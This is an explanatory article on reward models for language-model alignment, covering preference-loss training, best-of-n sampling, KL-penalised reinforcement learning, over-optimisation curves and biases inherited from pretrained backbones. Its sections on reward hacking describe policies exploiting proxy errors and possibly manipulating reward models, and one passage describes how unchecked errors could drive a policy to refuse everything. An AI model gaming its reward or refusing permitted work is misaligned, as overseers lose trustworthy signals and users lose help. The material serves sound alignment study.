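# Reward Models for Language-Model Alignment: Score-Network Design and Ensembles

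## What a reward model is and how it is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, meant to reflect how good the response is. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models to train them and to pick the best of several candidate answers. The network is usually a language model pretrained to predict text from a very large corpus, with its output layer replaced by a new one. Developers train it further on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response that a person or another AI system preferred. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned a higher reward.

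Developers learn the reward from data because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, illustrated the problem with a robot scrambling an egg. A person can see at once whether the robot has done it properly, but a formula over the robot's sensor readings will probably miss what the person wanted, and the robot will then satisfy the formula instead of the person. A human could in principle score every attempt, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience. So they trained a network on a small number of human judgements and used its output as the reward. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, instead of giving numerical scores, because people found comparisons easier in some tasks and they were just as useful for training the network.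 About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Text has the same difficulty. ROUGE, the standard automatic metric for summaries, mostly counts words shared with a reference summary and tracks human judgement poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, collecting 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate such references.

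### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT in three steps that later work copied. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which gave a policy that could follow instructions passably. They then sampled between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, had labelers rank them, and trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Finally, they had the policy answer 31,000 further prompts without human labels and used reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

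Labelers can produce many comparison pairs with little effort by ranking several responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. But these pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch.

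Most of the compared responses came from the policy before reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore learns to score the kind of text the early policy produces, but later has to score responses from a policy that has changed. Developers can collect new comparisons from the improved policy and repeat the cycle, though this requires more labeling.

As of 2026, this pipeline is one part of a longer process. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results. Learned reward models are used mostly in preference tuning, where the goal is style, helpfulness or judgement and there is no known answer to check against.

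### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A comparison says which response won and gives no score for either. To get scores out of comparisons, one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

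Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If response A has a reward of 1.5 and response B has 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates how likely each player is to win.

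Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed choice:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeler preferred A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B. A network that scores A and B equally has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the preferred response, but more and more slowly. The size of its slope with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability of the observed choice, so pairs that the network already gets right with confidence barely change its weights, while pairs it gets wrong have a much larger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this "logistic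 regression on reward differences".

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the data exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.5. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and researchers set it by hand. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the loss either. This matters when someone averages the scores of several models.

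Giving each response a single number forces preferences into a consistent order, so if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their preferences. The formula also implies that labelers almost never err when the gap in reward is large, but people sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answered at random, and they counted ties as half a vote for each side. The losses in the two OpenAI language papers include neither adjustment.

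### The standard scoring network

The network that computes r(x, y) has changed little since 2020. Its largest part is the backbone, the pretrained language model. The prompt and the response go in as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the backbone computes a hidden state at each token, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. An ordinary language model would pass that vector through a final layer that gives probabilities for the next token. In a reward model a much smaller layer, the score head, takes its place. The standard choice is to take the hidden state h at the last real token and apply a linear layer,

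r(x, y) = w·h + b,

in which w is a vector of learned weights and b a single learned number. The reason for choosing the last token is simple enough: these language models read from left to right, so only the final position has access to the whole response. The score has no upper or lower limit.

*CRISP* (2026), a project on culturally appropriate behaviour, still uses this design, with a randomly initialised linear head on Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and trains all the weights in both the backbone and the head. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, instead freezes a 1-billion-parameter Llama backbone and trains only the head, a two-layer network with about a million parameters. A linear head on that backbone would have had 2,049. Training takes little compute when the backbone is frozen, but the head must then score answers from hidden states that pretraining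 shaped for predicting text.

A designer can choose which pretrained model to start from, how much of it to train, where in the sequence to read the hidden state, and what kind of head to add. The output can also take different forms. An explicit reward model is a network with a score head. An implicit reward model has no score head, and its reward measures how much more probable a trained language model makes a response than a reference model does. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text or gives the probability of a token that stands for a verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, treat explicit and generative models as the two mainstream designs and see the field moving towards generative ones. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, adds the choices of whether the model scores each response alone or compares two side by side, and whether it judges the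 finished response or every step of the reasoning. A designer can also train several reward models and combine their scores in an ensemble.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore requires generating n responses instead of one.

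Best-of-n still changes the distribution of answers that come out, and researchers measure by how much with the KL divergence. For an optimised policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely have written. For best-of-n the usual formula is

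KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 1.84 for n = 16. It rises slowly: 1,000 samples correspond to about 6, and it takes about 60,000 to reach 10.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers state it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most return the good output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when repeats among the n samples are unlikely, or more precisely when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. That usually seems a safe assumption for replies of a paragraph or more, but it fails for one-word answers.

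### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The other use is to train the policy itself. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each answer requires only one sample.

Maximising the score alone has a bad end point. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, and this would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy and maximise

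E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where the average runs over responses from π, and β sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve more trust.

This objective has an exact solution:

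π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The best policy π⋆ is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, writing the objective in terms of π⋆ gives β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π⋆ ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π⋆.

If the starting policy writes two responses equally often and their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5 as before, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes the higher-reward one e times as often as the other. That is 73% of the time if these are the only two responses. At β = 0.1 the ratio is e¹⁰, about 22,000 to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice because it is a sum over every possible response, so PPO only moves the policy towards π⋆ and may stop well short of it.

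Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves its choice unchanged. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. For example, doubling every reward has the same effect on π⋆ as halving β. A reward model can therefore rank responses well and still be a poor training signal because its gaps are wrong.

### Pairwise accuracy, proxy reward and gold reward

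The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and when the labels come from people, disagreement among them keeps the ceiling well below 100%. Ouyang and colleagues divided labelers into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models predicted the choices of labelers from their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so the models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have.

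Benchmarks with verified answers leave more room for improvement. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly ask a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. The best model they list averaged 84.1. They also warn against just choosing the top scorer for reinforcement learning, since the best choice depends on the policy being trained. One limitation of accuracy is that it depends only on which response scored higher, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts the same as one it gets right by 5.

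Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is also a poor guide to what happens once a policy has been optimised for high scores. Studying this requires two rewards. The proxy reward is the learned score that best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises, and the gold reward is the score that represents the true goal. Human judgement would be the natural gold standard, but measuring it repeatedly during training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then measure both rewards at every stage of optimisation.

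Using a gold model in place of human labelers makes large experiments affordable, and much of the later research on ensembles relies on some version of this setup. But it simplifies the real problem. The gold model always labels the same pair the same way, which human labelers do not, and in this study it shares its GPT-3 architecture with the proxies, so a weakness common to all such networks could go unnoticed. Even under these favourable conditions, past a certain point the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

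## How optimising against a learned reward goes wrong

Every learned reward scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors may well cancel out across a random batch, but they don't among the highest-scoring responses, because being scored too high helps a response reach the top. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for the reward model's errors as well as for quality.

In the simplest case, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The average gold reward of responses with a proxy score of s is then

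E[ gold | proxy = s ] = μ + (s − μ) · V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise),

where μ is the average gold reward, the noise averages zero and V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better, on average. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

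Noise of this kind wastes effort but does not lower the expected gold reward, which in the formula always rises with the proxy score. The gold reward falls only if the errors get worse as optimisation proceeds. They do, because changing the policy changes the text that the reward model scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

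Length is the standard example. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the training pairs, the reward model can learn that longer is always better. A policy trained on that score will write far more than is helpful, which Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments with the InstructGPT prompts. They call this extremal Goodhart. In a milder failure, selecting for length may gain nothing, because informative answers tend to be long but adding words to an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues also discuss policies that actively manipulate the reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

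### The over-optimisation curves

The foundational measurement of this problem comes from a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labelers. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their proxy models, using best-of-n with n up to 60,000 and PPO with no KL penalty, and repeated some runs with a 6-billion-parameter policy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

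The curves become simple when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d).

Roughly, a measures the early gain and b the damage that builds up with distance. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them, so the best evidence for them is that the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also fitted the new points well when they later ran n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right at the very start of training.

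For best-of-n, the slope of the gold-reward curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), with a value of a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The curve is a parabola, so the gold reward returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a value of b·d, and returns to zero at e times that distance.

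With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1, where d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4. Reaching that peak takes about 150 samples. At about 24 million samples, best-of-n does no better than a single response. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, where d = 2.72 and the KL divergence is 7.4.

Larger reward models withstand optimisation better. The coefficient b falls smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-n, a also changes smoothly with proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of a fits proxies of every size. Under reinforcement learning, b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's position, so a small reduction in b moves the peak a long way. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example shifts the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4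 to about 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the data did not make up for having too little. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

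The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion one, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses faster. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers. These comparisons cover only two policy sizes, so the evidence is limited. The KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, even though developers add it partly to prevent over-optimisation. It only made the policy stop changing earlier, which stopping the run by hand would also have done. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depends on their training settings.

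They also found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

The responses to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrate over-optimisation. Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top response was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge". Individual prompts are noisy, and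 the gold score declines smoothly only when averaged over many of them.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training should delay the decline. The formula gives an extra gold reward of b·d·log k if a run covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, assuming that a and b stay the same and distances add across rounds. Four rounds would add about 1.9 to the peak of 1.36 in the example. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the assumptions are strong. Their set-up also leaves out human labelling errors, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

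### Which errors make the gold reward fall

Independent normal noise would only slow the rise of the gold reward, so something else must make it turn down. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give part of the explanation by looking at extreme errors. They treat the proxy as true reward plus error and study what happens as the KL penalty weakens. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and both are light-tailed, meaning that large values become rare at least exponentially fast. If the true reward has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero. With heavy-tailed error, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true reward than that policy.

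The proof of the second result relies on a policy that behaves normally almost all the time but gives probability c/t to responses that score above a very high threshold t. This raises the average proxy reward by about c. If such responses are not too rare under the original policy, this requires little KL divergence, and the amount shrinks to zero as t grows.

Real reward models seem not to be this bad. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the distributions were mostly close to normal, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best scored 2.24, against 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

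With light-tailed errors, the gold reward can fall only if the errors depend on quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the two are independent. This fits the explanation Gao and colleagues prefer for the coefficient b, that errors grow as the policy moves away from familiar text.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves for the true reward under best-of-n and related methods: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The proxy reward rises in all four cases, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell them apart.

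### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√( min( log M, K ) ).

The derivation uses a simplified model in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and whoever chooses the M pairs to compare does not know the rewards. Two separate limits apply to any policy, however it uses the data.

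One limit comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality states that the average of any function f under a distribution P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P be the optimised policy, Q the starting policy, and f the reward above average multiplied by some number t. For normal rewards the second term is t²σ²/2, so

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

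The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. Around 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these could gain no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

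Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to both limits. They take √(2M) responses and compare each with every other, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant ranked responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-n with n = e^K, and it stays within the budget. Its gain grows like σ√(2K) until the relevant ranked responses run out. Because there are only √(2M) of these instead of 2M, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of up to √2 for large budgets. The same argument works with noisy labels if one ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won.

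The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data helps very slowly, since raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55.

I should be careful about how much of over-optimisation this theory covers.

The proxy in the proof is the average gold reward of each response given the data. Under every policy, the expected gold reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy harder may stop raising the expected gold reward but can never lower it. The theorem explains how high the gold reward can get, but the fall after the peak comes from the errors of real networks.

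The experiment tests the dependence on M. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so gold and proxy had different architectures, unlike in 2022. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

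For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies, the √(log M) fit explained 98.9% and 97.2%. Reweighting the 8,192 responses to imitate the exact solution of KL-penalised training gave similar results, as did drawing noisy labels, which flipped a third of the comparisons.

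The evidence against power laws is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and its difference from √(log M) could easily be due to chance. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. The tests clearly favoured the square root only for the larger proxies with exact labels. Each fit also uses only ten trained models. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. The curve could look different for data like InstructGPT's, which had at most 36 pairs per prompt.

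### The exact gain and the cost of proxy errors

The limit σ√(2K) assumes normal rewards. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, drop that assumption and find the exact gain of the best policy under a KL penalty. The derivation starts from the solution π⋆ = π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r = β · log( π⋆/π₀ ) + β · log Z.

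The average of the right-hand side under π⋆ is β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀) + β log Z, and under π₀ it is −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π⋆) + β log Z. Subtracting one from the other removes Z:

gain = β · [ KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π⋆) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences between the two policies in both directions. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the best policy at β = 1 raises the average reward by 0.231, which equals the sum of the two KL divergences, 0.111 and 0.120.

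For normally distributed rewards, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees exactly with the older rule that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, although they present it as a correction to that rule. If the reward has mean μ and variance σ² under π₀, multiplying π₀ by exp(r/β) shifts the mean to μ + σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged, so the gain is σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which is σ²/(2β²) in either direction. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two directions, so β times it is σ²/β, and σ√(2·KL) is also σ²/β. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derive from the KL budget is therefore exact for normal rewards, but other reward distributions give different curves.

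The gain can also be written as a covariance under the starting policy. If a developer optimises r but cares about some other reward r′, the gain in r′ is

Cov( r′, exp(r/β) / E[exp(r/β)] ).

This lets a developer estimate how much the best possible policy would gain without any training, by sampling responses from the starting policy and scoring them. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough in the experiments, but a small β needs more because a few high-scoring samples then dominate the average.

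The same formula gives the cost of using a proxy. Let ε be the proxy reward minus the gold reward r*. Compared with optimising the gold reward directly, the loss of gold reward is

Cov( r*, w · ( 1 − exp(ε/β) / E⋆[exp(ε/β)] ) ),

where w = exp(r*/β)/E[exp(r*/β)] and E⋆ is the average under the policy that is optimal for the gold reward. The error enters through exp(ε/β). Overrating a response by 1 point therefore makes it more probable by the same factor as a real advantage of 1 point would, which is e at β = 1 and e¹⁰ at β = 0.1. This explains why a weak penalty makes the same reward model so much more dangerous.

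Large errors do not always lead to a large loss, though. If ε is independent of the gold reward, the term in brackets averages to zero, and so the covariance is zero. Independent error therefore does not reduce the gold reward at a fixed β, but it does increase the KL divergence. If the gold reward and the error are normal with equal variances, half of the KL divergence goes into raising the error, and the gain in gold reward at a given KL divergence falls by a factor of √2. The serious losses come from errors that are systematically related to quality, as the 2022 curves also suggest.

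The Bradley-Terry loss can fail to penalise such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues imagine a dataset in which labelers compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. The reward model could add 10 points to every refusal without changing its loss, since the extra points cancel within each pair. Optimisation would then push the policy towards refusing everything. They suggest collecting data on how much better one response is than another, which would determine the size of the gaps between rewards. They also prove that averaging many reward models shrinks the loss if the models' errors cancel out on average.

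Their experiments compare real methods with the theoretical limit. On BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the largest possible gain for a 7-billion-parameter policy was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, while the best runs of PPO and of GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached 2.08 and 2.12. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n reached 0.385 of a possible 0.387. These results show that best-of-n gets nearly all the proxy reward available at a given KL divergence, but they don't measure whether people preferred its answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, find that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking even when success is measured by how often a response wins a comparison instead of by its average reward. They propose a variant that provably removes the problem.

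### When the reward model barely separates responses

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. If it ranks three answers correctly but scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, its pairwise accuracy is perfect, but the scores are so close that they give reinforcement learning almost no signal to favour one answer over another.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

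(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

A variance 1,000 times smaller thus makes this minimum time 10 times longer. Earlier work had shown that this happens because the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change that training makes to the policy's weights, shrinks towards zero along with the variance. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the policy cannot quickly move to a place where the gradient is larger.

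A policy can therefore improve arbitrarily slowly even when its reward model is perfectly accurate. In a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable probability, a policy can also provably improve quickly with a reward model that puts almost every pair in the wrong order, if that model gives a high score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. These are extreme cases, and the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, reward models can differ widely in how well they train a policy.

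They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward, which kept its ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They then scaled all rewards to a common range and measured the values below, shown for three of the proxies.

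| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, only the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, only UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy even did better than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage disappears with longer training, because the gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall. Training on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

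After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, the five proxies and the compressed gold reward. The compressed one was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. In the table, the proxy with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the responses it would have to score, so benchmark accuracy can be misleading.

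Multiplying all the rewards by 10 did not change the results in preliminary experiments. It multiplies the variance by 100, but it also scales up the noise in the gradient estimate, which training computes from a limited number of samples. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between good and bad responses. They also note that ensembles, which researchers mostly propose as a remedy for over-optimisation, might make a flat reward less likely. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of responses, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

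Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate the responses of one policy and give nearly the same score to everything another policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four, which scored 65.4 on the original RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy and increased proxy reward the most, but its errors kept it from producing the highest gold reward.

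## The pretrained model beneath the score

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same loss can still give different rewards if they started from different backbones. A backbone is pretrained on many orders of magnitude more data than reward training uses. A widely used open preference set from 2024 has about 77,000 pairs, and the largest curated one has 26 million. When reward training begins, the backbone's hidden states already differ between a rude answer and a polite one, or between a correct proof and nonsense. The comparisons mostly determine which of these differences affect the reward, and whether they raise or lower it.

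Skills are the most visible thing a reward model inherits from its pretrained model. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from several backbones on two preference datasets. On the mathematics questions of RewardBench 2, their best reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct scored 71.6, while one built on a Llama model ten times larger scored 69.9. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the choice of preference data had no consistent effect on the mathematics scores.

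Reward models are also slightly biased towards text from their own backbone. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Those built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The bias was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

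### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for differences in values instead of skills. They gave a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer. This method always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, while sampling can miss them. Some of the team had introduced it in 2025, when they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

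To get from an anecdote to a measurement, they used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The first covers agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, relationships with others ("love", "family"). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They scored these words with ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, using 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Because reward scales are arbitrary, they compared the words' ranks rather than their scores.

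On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On prompts for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For two normal distributions with equal spread, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one 61% of the time. This effect is moderate, but it is larger among the top answers, which matter most for optimisation. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included on average five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

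The second list gives weaker evidence. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept their direction, which suggests that the backbone affects how highly those words score whatever the question, not only how favorably the model rates the things they stand for.

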